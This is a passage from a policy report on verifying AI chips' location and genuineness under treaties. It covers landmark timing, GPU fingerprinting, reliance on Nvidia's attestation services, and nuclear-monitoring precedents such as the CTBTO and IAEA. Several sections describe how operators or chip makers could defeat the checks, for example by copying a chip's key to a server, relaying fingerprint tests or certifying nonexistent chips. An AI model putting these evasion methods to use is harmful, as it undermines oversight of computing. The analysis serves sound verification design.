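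A network of rivals could require short reply times at more landmarks than might be reporting false ones. The quorum rule for joint verdicts then applies with landmarks in place of verifiers, but only landmarks near the declared site count. Rivals could not rely on drawing a circle around each landmark and looking for the chip where the circles overlap, because one falsely short time would shrink the overlap to an area near the landmark that reported it.

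Each owner should first publish a hash of its result and reveal the result only after all the hashes are public. Otherwise, an ally of the host could wait for the honest figures and invent one that fits them.

If one landmark reports 3 ms and its neighbours report 40 ms, that does not prove the landmark's owner lied. The chip's operator could have answered that landmark promptly and delayed its replies to the others, which could make an honest rival look dishonest. Network faults also cause differences, so *Location Verification for AI Chips* advises comparing results over hours or days and flagging only a consistent pattern.

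### When someone copies the chip's key

All these arrangements assume that the chip itself signs the reply. An operator who extracted its key could put a copy on an ordinary server at the declared site and ship the chip abroad. Honest landmarks would then measure the distance to the server and get consistent results. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that this would defeat checks based on timing and stored keys. They propose identifying each GPU by physical characteristics of its hardware. Their method recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small trials.

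*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* combines a similar fingerprint with network timing. It argues that this prevents a nearby server from standing in for a distant chip, because the server cannot reproduce the chip's fingerprint. But its test of a chip's memory layout takes about 2.5 seconds, so an operator could forward the test to a GPU thousands of kilometres away with little visible delay. The fingerprint would show which GPU did the work but not where it was.

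### Accuracy and cost

The evidence from real AI chips is limited. Avellar and Grunewald describe the demonstration on Nvidia's H100 as rudimentary and give no error figure.

The tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* measured how accurately they could locate a machine, but they timed the rented machine's network connection, not a reply signed by the GPU. They placed a machine with Nvidia's B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre, and one with the older V100 within 270 km. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations tried.

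Accuracy depended mostly on how close the nearest probe was. The smallest circle had a radius of 79 km for the B200 and 298 km for the V100. A test with fewer, more distant landmarks on a machine claimed to be in Sofia gave a smallest circle with a radius of 3,168 km, and the result fitted both Sofia and Reykjavik.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* cites two other tests, both on ordinary computers. A European study located them to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a US study got similar results with 450. That accuracy would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

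Brass and Aarne think that several dozen landmark servers would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. They estimate that the whole system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. They tentatively estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so running 50 of them would cost $100,000 to $325,000 a year.

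Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They credit it to Brass and Aarne, whose report contains no such figure. Even if seven states each ran 50 landmarks, the total at Brass and Aarne's prices would be at most about $2.3 million a year. Checking declared sites under a treaty would take more landmarks, because each site would need several nearby.

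Secure equipment could cost more than the servers. Brass and Aarne designed their system mainly to catch smugglers, and expect it to deter companies that fear discovery. They consider verifying treaties harder because the attackers have large resources and do not mind being caught. For treaty verification, they call for provably secure hardware or software, and they expect their own method only to raise such attackers' costs and occasionally catch them.

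## What stays in the chip maker's hands when there are many verifiers?

Rival states can run their own verifiers and landmarks, but these all rely on keys that the chip maker certified. Adding verifiers spreads the work of checking evidence, though every verifier still depends on the maker's decisions about which chips are genuine, which firmware is acceptable and which certificates remain valid.

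### What a "local" verifier still takes from Nvidia

Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can use Nvidia's cloud verifier, NRAS, to check a GPU, but it then issues no verdict if NRAS is unavailable. Intel also offers a local verifier, which reduces that risk but still depends on Nvidia for reference values and certificate status. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a platform that runs AI inside protected processors and relies on the same two Nvidia services.

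Nvidia's documentation page *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the company's cloud service as the most secure option. That is reasonable advice for a bank worried about intruders on its own servers, but not for a rival state worried about Nvidia.

A local verifier needs three things from Nvidia, and losing them would have different effects.

The root certificate is the easiest to keep, because a verifier needs to obtain it only once. States can compare their copies to check that nobody received a false one. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's verifier also stores a separate root certificate for the reference values. If Nvidia stopped distributing either certificate, existing verifiers would keep working. The chips' own certificates would last too, since Intel's sample verdict gives their expiry date as 31 December 9999.

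Reference values are harder to keep current, because every driver and vBIOS version has its own file. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a wiki page with examples from April 2025, shows how users can list and download the files, so a state could copy the whole collection. If Nvidia withheld the file for a new version, a verifier could still confirm a chip's identity but not its firmware. Operators could stay on an older version, but they would miss later security fixes. A strict verifier would also reject copied files once their certificates expired, even if the contents had not changed. In Intel's sample, the certificates behind the vBIOS and driver values expire in October and December 2027.

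If Nvidia altered a file and signed it again, a verifier would accept the new version. A state with the old copy could prove that Nvidia had signed two different files for the same firmware, but it would not know which one was accurate.

Verifiers depend on Nvidia most urgently for certificate status. The sample answer from Nvidia's revocation service is valid for only a day, and according to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, the company's software never stores an answer for longer than the period Nvidia sets. If Nvidia stopped answering, verifiers that follow this rule would run out of valid answers within about a day, however many states ran them. If Nvidia answered "revoked", the check would fail, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and replace it.

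Each status request also lets Nvidia learn which chip a state is checking, even if the state runs its own verifier. A state could avoid this by downloading a list of every revoked certificate, if one existed for chips. The certificate behind the reference values for one of Nvidia's network cards already gives an address for such a list, as the IETF page shows.

Alternatively, one state could ask on behalf of the network and pass on Nvidia's signed answer. The request can include a random number, so each state could contribute a number and the request could carry a hash of them all, as it would when the states challenge a chip. Each state would then know that the answer was fresh, and Nvidia would not know which of them wanted it.

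Access also depends on Nvidia's terms. Without an enterprise licence, customers may use Nvidia's attestation services to develop a confidential-computing service, but not to offer one commercially. The stricter terms for the research version bar customers from using it in production, or from using its output to develop competing products without written approval. Nvidia also announced that its attestation services would require a key linked to an Nvidia account from 15 August 2025. Intel's documentation from June 2026 still describes the key for Nvidia's remote attestation service as optional, but warns that Nvidia does not guarantee the level of service without one.

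Nvidia sells Trust Outpost, which works without a constant connection by keeping copies of reference values and certificate status on the customer's premises. The company recommends it for isolated systems and for countries with strict rules on where data may go. However, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, access requires an agreement with the company. A state that feared being cut off would need that agreement before any dispute began.

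### What a maker could do under government orders

A verifier network makes several abuses much harder than with a single backend. For example, no operator alone could pass a failed chip, because the other members would have the same evidence. Three hypothetical abuses remain possible for the chip maker.

The maker could certify keys for chips that do not exist. Every verifier would find a valid signature and certificate, so the fake chip would pass whether approval required four of seven verifiers or all seven. A state could then report a full data centre while some of its real chips ran elsewhere.

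The chip maker could also approve altered firmware, which would then match the reference values in every verifier. Even honest firmware is difficult for outsiders to assess. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University studied six routes that data takes between an H100 and its host machine. They found weaknesses in several of them, such as unencrypted details about commands that an attacker on the host could read or change. They could not judge the security of the route that ordinary GPU programs use, because Nvidia does not publish the relevant code.

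Finally, the maker could revoke the certificates of a rival's chips. Everyone would notice, but nobody outside the company could be sure whether the keys had leaked. Nvidia's verdicts have a field for the reason, but Nvidia fills it in. It would be harder to notice if the maker kept answering "good" for a key that had leaked, and verifiers would continue to accept that key.

A network makes it riskier for the chip maker to treat states differently. If Nvidia told a Chinese verifier that a certificate was revoked and an American verifier that the same certificate was good, both answers would carry Nvidia's signature, and the two states could compare them and prove the contradiction. To avoid being caught this way, Nvidia would have to give every state the same false answer.

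Which abuse matters most depends on the relationship between the maker and the state being inspected. A friendly maker could help that state pass off false chips as genuine, while a hostile one could make the state's genuine chips fail verification. China would therefore have reason to worry about false keys when inspecting Nvidia chips in the United States, and about revocation when using Nvidia chips at home.

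### Why chip features are only one layer of six

Baker and colleagues considered what states could rely on if they did not trust the maker. Their RAND working paper from July 2025 draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been through formal peer review. It describes six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record data passing between chips or servers
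- sensors that measure physical signs of computing, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could be enough to verify compliance without the others. The first layer gives verifiers the clearest view of what a chip computes, because with the other five they have to infer it from outside. The first layer also depends most on the companies that designed and made the chip.

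They list untrusted supply chains among this layer's inherent problems, especially for checks between the United States and China. Hardware security researchers often assume that the factory might be dishonest but the designer is honest. Under a treaty, a government might tell its designers, factories, cloud companies and users to work together against the verifier. The verifier would then lose the usual option of trusting one company to check another. Designers can normally also sign firmware updates, so inspecting the original chip would not show what it runs later.

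Even without a hostile government, the record of hardware security is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. They also note that Nvidia's GPUs lack a region used only for security functions, which would be simpler to protect, and that Nvidia said it had no programme to reward outsiders who find flaws.

Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but hardware flaws are usually permanent. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, on-chip checks will probably have flaws that nobody can repair. They also say that existing features might be secure enough.

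### Recognising a chip without the maker's key

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. Hardware fingerprints are meant to work even if that happens, and they could also help against a maker that has issued keys falsely.

Tee and Happel fingerprint chips using small differences left by manufacturing. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it, which varies slightly from chip to chip. The checker also sends a random number that changes the race, so an operator cannot simply replay an earlier result.

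The test covered 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with ten runs on each GPU for each of two random numbers. This made 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. The program used eight of every ten runs as the reference and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. It succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time with a single run and 100 per cent of the time when it used the better match of two.

With so few GPUs, even the perfect score leaves room for error. The lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is 98.5 per cent, which would mean 150 mistakes in a round of 10,000 chips. Tee and Happel say larger fleets would probably also need more reference runs for each chip. Their test always picked the closest match among 24 known GPUs, while a monitoring system would also have to recognise when a chip was not on its list. They have not yet shown that fingerprints remain stable after a chip is moved, restarted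 or run at different temperatures.

Two other studies show less about individual chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports that timing patterns told two Blackwell chips apart without any certificate from the maker, and stayed almost identical under heavy load. But the chips were an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which have different numbers of processing units, so the result does not show that the method could separate two chips of the same model. The fingerprint in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in calculations, which identify the model but not the individual chip.

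Tee and Happel propose recording the first fingerprint of each chip before chips are sold. If Nvidia kept the list, states would again rely on Nvidia to say which chips were genuine. A joint team from several states could instead take the fingerprints when chips arrived at a data centre. Later checks would then show whether a chip was one the team had seen.

The method would not show which firmware the chip was running. The fingerprint program must also run through Nvidia's driver and firmware, so the states would have to trust that neither distorts the result. Tee and Happel say that knowledge of a GPU's inner workings would greatly help in testing whether anyone could fake a fingerprint. Nvidia has that knowledge, so a maker working with the inspected state would be the hardest opponent for this method.

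### Which remedies would help?

The maker could publish every certificate and every approved firmware version in a public log that others can copy. It could not show one state a special certificate or firmware list without the others finding out. But a false key, made for a chip that does not exist, would look like any other entry. Nvidia shipped 4 million GPUs in 2023, so 10,000 invented ones would have added 0.25 per cent to the total. States could compare the log with factory output or trade data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research that uses customs records to trace hidden chip supply chains, but customs categories are broad and a discrepancy of this size would be easy to miss.

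**Joint inspection.** Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors take apart randomly chosen chips, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the maker's design. They would also have to check the design for hidden functions. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by examining different layers on different copies, or by scanning only the part responsible for security. They might also need to examine the memory that holds the first start-up code, because that code measures the rest of the firmware and attestation gives no independent check on the code itself.

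The maker would have to reveal valuable designs, although Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of this information. Sampling chips from the production line would not reveal keys for chips that do not exist. Inspectors would instead have to visit the data centre, count the chips and request evidence from each one.

**Countersigned firmware.** A chip could be designed to load only firmware that both its maker and a second party have signed. This would require a new generation of chips if the code that checks signatures is in permanent memory. Verifiers could get part of the benefit sooner by accepting only reference values that a second party has countersigned. Altered firmware would still load, but it would fail verification.

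The second party's signature would be worth little unless that party could read the firmware's source code and confirm that the approved file was built from it. The second party could also delay an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides instead run an approved start-up together in a protected environment and record the measurements themselves. The states would then no longer depend on the maker's list, but they would still need to know what the firmware does.

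Copies of the reference values protect a network if the maker withdraws or rewrites old files. They do not help with new firmware, and copies of revocation status answers soon expire. States could agree in advance to accept the last good answer for 30 days if the revocation service stopped responding, but a key that leaked during those 30 days would still pass.

A party other than the chip maker could create a second root key and use it to certify each chip's public key. The chips would not need to change, because they would sign evidence with the same private keys as before. If the second party certified only chips that its staff had seen, a chip that did not exist would have no second certificate. A verifier could also keep accepting a chip that the maker had revoked without good reason. The verifiers could hold the second root key jointly, using a threshold signature, so that no state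 could certify chips alone.

Staff would have to examine every chip, which is slow for fleets of thousands. The second root also could not rule out that the factory had kept a copy of the private key when it made the chip, and it would provide no evidence about the firmware.

Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices outside the AI chip that both sides have examined. The designs should be simple, open and the same for everyone. The inspected state would scan the devices for spying functions, while the verifying state would buy them from suppliers it trusted and put them in cases that show signs of tampering. A power meter might also reveal chips that do not exist, since they would use no electricity.

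The guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal belongs to this group. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to base its security on open-source designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Anyone can examine an open design, but Baker and colleagues warn that the verifier must still confirm that the finished chip uses it.

Recording traffic would be harder than measuring power. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the devices could keep only samples. No one yet knows how to tell from these samples whether a data centre ran only its declared programs. The chips may also encrypt the traffic when they run in the protected mode used for confidential computing. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving that mode off during normal operation and testing a small share of the hardware with it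 on.

| Remedy | Keys for chips that do not exist | Altered firmware | Unjustified revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public logs | Reveal keys hidden from some states | Reveal secret versions, not hidden functions | Reveal it but do not reverse it |
| Joint inspection | Works if inspectors count chips on site | May find hidden functions in sampled chips | No effect |
| Countersigned firmware | No effect | Works if the second signer can read the code | No effect |
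| Cached copies | No effect | Protect old reference values only | Buy time if status answers stop |
| Second root | Works if staff see every chip | No effect | Lets verifiers overrule it |
| Separate devices | A power meter may reveal missing chips | May reveal undeclared computing | No effect |

No single remedy covers all three abuses. A second root and countersigned reference values would together address most of the problem, and neither requires new chips. States could create the second root without the maker's help if they had access to the data centres, but they would need the maker's cooperation to review the firmware.

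### If American and Chinese chips have different roots

A treaty between the United States and China would probably have to cover chips from both countries, because Nvidia sells few chips in China and Chinese companies would rely increasingly on domestic suppliers. A Chinese maker would certify its chips with its own root key, and Nvidia would do the same for American ones. Every verifier could store both root certificates but would also need reference values and certificate status from both makers. An American verifier that looked up a chip's certificate status with a Chinese revocation service would reveal which chip it was checking, just as a Chinese verifier would now reveal this to Nvidia.

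Separate roots would reduce the danger of unjustified revocation. Neither government could revoke most of its rival's chips, because the rival would have bought them at home. A third country that used chips from both suppliers would lose only part of its fleet if one supplier turned against it.

If both American and Chinese chips were inspected, the danger of false keys and altered firmware would grow, because each state would be inspecting chips from a maker under its rival's authority. China could order a Chinese company to certify chips that don't exist, and the United States could do the same with an American one. These risks would not cancel out, but each state would have something to offer in return for access to the other's factories and firmware. Beijing has nothing similar to offer while only American chips are inspected.

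The two industries could also help check each other's equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier run the same computation on devices from different suppliers, so that a hidden function in one device would show up as a difference in the results. If one device came from each country, the method would fail only if both had the same flaw or the two suppliers had cooperated. This would protect the computers that analyse the evidence, but the chips under inspection would still need a second root or an on-site count, since evidence from an American chip cannot confirm that a Chinese one exists.

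## What do shared monitoring systems in arms control show?

No group of states has yet checked AI chips jointly, but rival governments have shared nuclear monitoring for decades. The network that monitors the nuclear test ban gives every member the same data and lets each reach its own conclusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material itself and keeps what it learns confidential. It also took over U.S. inspections of American nuclear exports, the closest precedent for opening a one-country system to others.

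### The test ban's monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network.

The treaty text, as reprinted by CTBTO (2023), provides for 321 stations. Of these, 170 detect seismic waves, 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 listen for very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and 11 listen for sound in the oceans. The CTBTO counts 337 facilities, including the laboratories that analyse air samples, and says nearly 90 per cent are operating.

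The state that hosts a station normally owns and operates it. The organisation sets the technical standards, pays most of the costs and may enter the station to check its equipment and communication links. With a sealed landmark on a rival's territory, the foreign state would own the equipment instead of the host.

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, either directly or through a national data centre. The Vienna centre stores everything and must give all member states equal access to the raw data and its own analysis. Within hours of a suspected test, members receive its location, magnitude, time and depth, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*.

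The centre also filters out events that look like earthquakes or mining blasts, and publishes a score showing how well each event fits its criteria. The treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to the member states. A state can ask the centre to apply the state's own criteria or install software the state has written, normally for free. Small states can rely on the standard analysis, and a state that distrusts it can repeat the work from the raw data.

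States have to decide together only when one of them requests an on-site inspection. Once the treaty is in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve each request, so 22 members could block one. Nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state may not serve on the inspection team.

Governments can access the CTBTO's monitoring data, but it is not open to everyone. Each state nominates its authorised users through its diplomatic mission or official contact point, according to CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*. Researchers can use the data through a separate service. *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* lists tsunami warnings and the study of marine mammals as example uses.

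### How the stations sign their data

A host state could try to alter its station's data before sending them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes two defences. Analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network, and the stations sign their data.

A security token at the station generates a key pair. The operators send the public key to a certificate authority in Vienna, which issues the station's certificate. The station then signs each block of data. The Vienna centre and the national data centres can all check the signatures, and the Vienna centre excludes data that fail the check from event detection. The equipment sits in a locked vault or building with a switch that reports intrusions.

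In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key signatures for multilateral monitoring. With a shared secret key, any state that could check the data could also forge it.

The members also had to agree on who would certify the stations' keys. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how a monitoring organisation of mutually distrusting states did this. The paper does not name the organisation, but it is almost certainly the CTBTO, because RSA Conference's page *Scott Crawford* identifies Crawford as the former security chief of the CTBTO's data centre.

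A team at the station watches the equipment generate the key pair, then signs a message containing the public key. At the key management centre, a minimum number of authorised operators must confirm the team's signatures before the authority issues a certificate. The principle was that no single person should control any part of the system that trust depended on.

The organisation considered signing the certificates with a threshold signature but rejected the idea, partly because no practical version existed for the signature standard that several governments preferred. Those governments worried about exporting encryption technology, and the standard's keys could sign data but not encrypt it. The organisation instead used its procedures to require a minimum number of operators. This protection is weaker because anyone who gained control of the certificate authority's single signing key could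 bypass the operators.

When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, a quarter to a third of the stations were sending signed data. The system worked, but users found it burdensome, and those who did not understand it tended to think it took too much effort. The CTBTO has kept it going, and in April 2026 it scheduled training for station operators in generating keys and installing certificates.

### Five silent stations in August 2019

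On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Analysts concluded that Russia had probably been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Five of the network's seven radionuclide stations in Russia soon stopped transmitting.

Dubna and Kirov, the two stations nearest the explosion, stopped sending data on 10 August, according to The Fiji Times. Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. The fifth station that stopped was Peleduy, according to DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019). By 13 August only two of the seven stations were still sending data, according to Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019).

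Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had communication and network problems. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov later called the transmissions "strictly voluntary" and said the organisation's mandate did not cover weapons development. His first point had some legal basis, because the treaty was not in force. The organisation paid for the stations, but Russia's Defence Ministry ran them.

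*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five independent station failures within days of each other were extremely unlikely. The calculation does not rule out a single fault that affected several stations, which is closer to what Russia claimed, but the stations were thousands of kilometres apart and stopped on different days.

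The stations' locations are less conclusive evidence. Some experts noted that the stations that stopped sending data were the ones most likely to detect the radioactive cloud. But one of them, Bilibino in the far east, lay outside the cloud's likely path on a map published by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo.

The rest of the network still supplied useful evidence. The Moscow Times reported that four stations detected an event that coincided with the explosion. They must have detected seismic or sound waves, since radioactive particles take days to drift to a station. The waves showed that something had exploded, but identifying the device would have required measuring the particles. Foreign stations were poorly placed to do that because, according to DW, the CTBTO's model had the cloud travelling almost entirely over Russian territory.

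Russia's own weather service then published some of the missing information. It reported four short-lived isotopes in nearby Severodvinsk. Pollack says these confirmed nuclear fission but revealed little else about the engine.

On 20 August, Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and sending the data they had missed, according to TASS. If the stations had signed the data when they recorded them, Russia could not have altered them during the delay without being detected. However, a signature does not show that a host left the air sampler running normally.

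The system therefore made the silence visible to all 184 signatories but could not compel Russia to end it. Cooperation continued afterwards, even though Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in November 2023. A month later, CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data* announced that all 32 Russian facilities were complete. The CTBTO had built the last one with the Defence Ministry's monitoring service. The two also planned to train station operators together at Dubna in April 2026, according to CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations*.

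### The IAEA and its regional partners

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. States keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium and report them to the agency. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

Other governments do not see most of this information. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the agency, with narrow exceptions, from sharing what it learns with any other state. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors may receive specific details that it needs. If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. Member states therefore receive the agency's conclusions but cannot repeat its checks, much like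 a relying party that receives only a verdict.

Euratom, a regional body that six West European countries set up by treaty in 1957, inspected its members' nuclear plants before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. Its members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in April 1973, and it took effect in February 1977. Euratom continued to inspect, and the IAEA checked Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements.

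Two sets of inspectors at the same plants duplicated much of each other's work. In 1992, the two bodies agreed to share equipment and laboratory analysis and to divide routine tasks, while each continued to draw its own conclusions. Sharing saves effort, but a fault in a shared camera could mislead both bodies. Shared collection of chip evidence has the same benefit and risk.

Argentina and Brazil are a closer parallel to rival states. Both had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each had reason to suspect the other. In July 1991, after several years of improving relations, they created a joint inspectorate, ABACC (the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

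In December 1991, Argentina, Brazil and their joint nuclear inspection agency, ABACC, signed an agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994. The IAEA uses ABACC's findings but must be able to reach its own conclusion. This gave the two rivals an outside check and reassured other countries that they were not covering for each other.

A serious IAEA failure was missing nuclear work that a state had not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre where the agency had regularly checked declared material. In 1997, the agency's board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. The agency also uses satellite images to assess states' declarations and plan inspections (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification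 methods for international AI agreements*). Chip attestation would similarly miss undeclared chips.

### How the United States handed over its inspections

From 1955, the United States supplied research reactors and nuclear fuel to other countries under bilateral agreements. The agreements generally gave it the right to inspect what it had supplied, so the exporter was also the verifier.

The IAEA's founding statute allowed it to take over bilateral inspections if both countries asked. Japan, the United States and the IAEA signed the first three-way agreement in September 1963, eight years after the bilateral programme began and six after the IAEA's founding. Other countries followed one at a time, and the agreement for India's Tarapur power station came only in January 1971.

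Part of the delay was technical. The IAEA's first inspection rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors, and the agency did not extend them to large ones until 1964. The delay was also political, because the Soviet Union opposed the agency's inspections at first and began to support them around 1963.

Several things made the handover possible. The United States could make inspection a condition of sale because it controlled a supply that other countries wanted. Its customers gained an inspector that did not belong to their supplier. From 1962, the United States also accepted IAEA inspection of a few of its own civilian reactors, which made the system look less one-sided.

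The three-way agreements also suspended US inspection rights only while the IAEA did the inspections, and did not cancel them. The United States could therefore hand over the job without having to trust the IAEA indefinitely.

The handover could not add inspection rights that the original supply agreement had left out. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it. Both were meant for peaceful use, but neither came with inspections. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

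Not every customer moved to the IAEA by the same route. The United States accepted Euratom's inspections in 1958, and the IAEA did not begin checking most of the plants Euratom inspected until an agreement to do so took effect in 1977.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

The five jobs of running a verifier were split differently in each shared monitoring system. Nuclear material has no signing key, so the nearest equivalent to holding one is vouching for the inspectors' seals and instruments.

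| Job | Test-ban network | IAEA with Euratom or ABACC | US exports after the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching for keys or equipment | The CTBTO certifies station keys after several operators approve | The inspectorates vouch for their seals and instruments | The IAEA vouches for its seals and instruments |
| Setting reference values | States agree on screening criteria and can add their own | Each state declares its material | The supplier and customer notify the IAEA of shipments |
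| Checking | The Vienna centre analyses the data, and states can repeat the work | Regional and IAEA inspectors | IAEA inspectors |
| Storing records | The Vienna centre, with copies in national centres | Each inspectorate keeps its own | The IAEA, while both governments keep their export papers |
| Acting on the result | Each state, or the Executive Council for inspections | The IAEA's board and the UN Security Council | The United States, which can stop supplies, and the IAEA's board |

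The first difference is scale. A team can visit all 321 stations and watch each one generate a key. Nvidia ships millions of data-centre GPUs a year, so inspectors could not do this for every chip. They would have to inspect data centres and sample the chips inside, much as the IAEA inspects plants and samples their material.

Members of the test-ban system can share raw data because the stations mostly belong to governments and measure vibrations and air samples, which no company regards as trade secrets. Chip evidence describes the equipment of competing private companies, so the IAEA's confidentiality rules suit it better, but they require states to trust the agency's conclusions. Euratom and ABACC offer a compromise, in which a second inspectorate sees the evidence but other governments do not.

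Instruments in several countries can also detect the same explosion, which is why silencing five stations did not hide the one at Nyonoksa. A chip's signed evidence comes only from the chip. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation, although satellites can help reveal data centres and power supplies. A state that blocked its chips' reports would therefore leave its rivals with much less evidence than Russia did.

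An eight-year wait for a new inspector was tolerable for reactors, which run for decades. Many AI chips would be obsolete in that time, and a handover that slow would have to cover chips that did not exist when the talks began.

Verifying AI chips also depends on their manufacturer in a way that nuclear verification does not. Any competent laboratory can measure uranium without asking the company that enriched it, and the test-ban stations use recording equipment from several manufacturers. The IAEA could take over American inspections because it needed access to the reactors but nothing like the daily certificate status that a chip verifier needs from Nvidia. The three-way agreements between supplier, customer and inspector did not need to include manufacturers, but Wasil and colleagues conclude that checks built into hardware require agreements that include the major hardware manufacturers.

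## Which early choices allow or prevent shared custody of the records?

Shared custody of the records depends partly on what Nvidia, Congress and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decide before any treaty exists. If the first operator deletes the records, or promises customers never to share them, a later treaty body could check each chip's current state but could not find out where it had been. The IAEA could take over American inspections because the reactors and their fuel were still there to measure, but a check on an AI chip leaves only its record.

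### The records and who would object to sharing them

Checking chips can produce five kinds of record, and each would have its own opponents.

| Record | What a later checker could do with it | Who would object, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | Repeat the whole attestation | Data-centre operators, because firmware versions show attackers which machines have known flaws. The chip maker, because part of the evidence is in a proprietary format |
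| Verdicts | See which chips passed, but not repeat the check | Companies whose chips failed, because a firmware fault might look like smuggling. Investigators, because a suspect might learn of the failure |
| Timings | Recalculate how far a chip could have been from each landmark | Governments with secret data centres, because timings from several landmarks narrow down a site |
| Register of chips and owners | Find missing chips and choose which to inspect | Chip makers, because it contains their customer lists. Governments, because it shows an enemy where their computing power is |
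| Telemetry, such as power use and workload | Estimate how much computing a site did | AI developers, because it can reveal when they train a model |

Raw evidence is the most valuable of these to an outsider, because it is the only one that the chip itself signs.

The register may be the hardest record to share. Export filings are a natural starting point for an American register, but Avellar and Grunewald note that, for commercial and national-security reasons, only BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officials can read them. Avellar and Grunewald would also like the register to include chips that third countries re-export. That would require help from foreign governments, which could ask for access in return.

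If a treaty covered only the location of chips, an operator could leave telemetry out of the shared records. A treaty that limited the amount of computing would need telemetry or similar data. In the audits of cloud companies that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the company calculates the amount of computing by multiplying a chip's peak speed by its utilisation, its active time and the number of chips. Fleet Intelligence records utilisation, among other data.

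### Fixing a record today and revealing it later

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) addresses a similar problem in nuclear talks. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea would have handed over a list of targets if the talks collapsed. The paper proposes that North Korea commit to a full declaration at once and reveal it site by site as the talks progress.

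The method is a hash commitment. A state adds a long random number to a record, publishes the hash of the two together, and keeps the record and the number secret. When it reveals them later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the record is the original, because nobody can feasibly find a different record with the same hash. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the record contained only the word "pass" or "fail", a rival could hash both words and see which one matched.

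Philippe and colleagues divided the map of North Korea into 151,200 points, of which about 100 to 200 would hold a site, and gave every point its own commitment. Opening one would reveal nothing about the others. If the United States suspected a site at a particular point, North Korea could open the commitment for that point and prove whether it had declared anything there. If it had declared nothing, inspectors would visit. An operator of chip checks could likewise make an entry for every chip every day, even when a chip did not reply.

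A commitment can also have layers. In the North Korean example, inspectors might first learn a site's type and location, and learn how many warheads it held only before a visit. A chip verifier could reveal the verdict first, and the evidence only if someone disputed the verdict.

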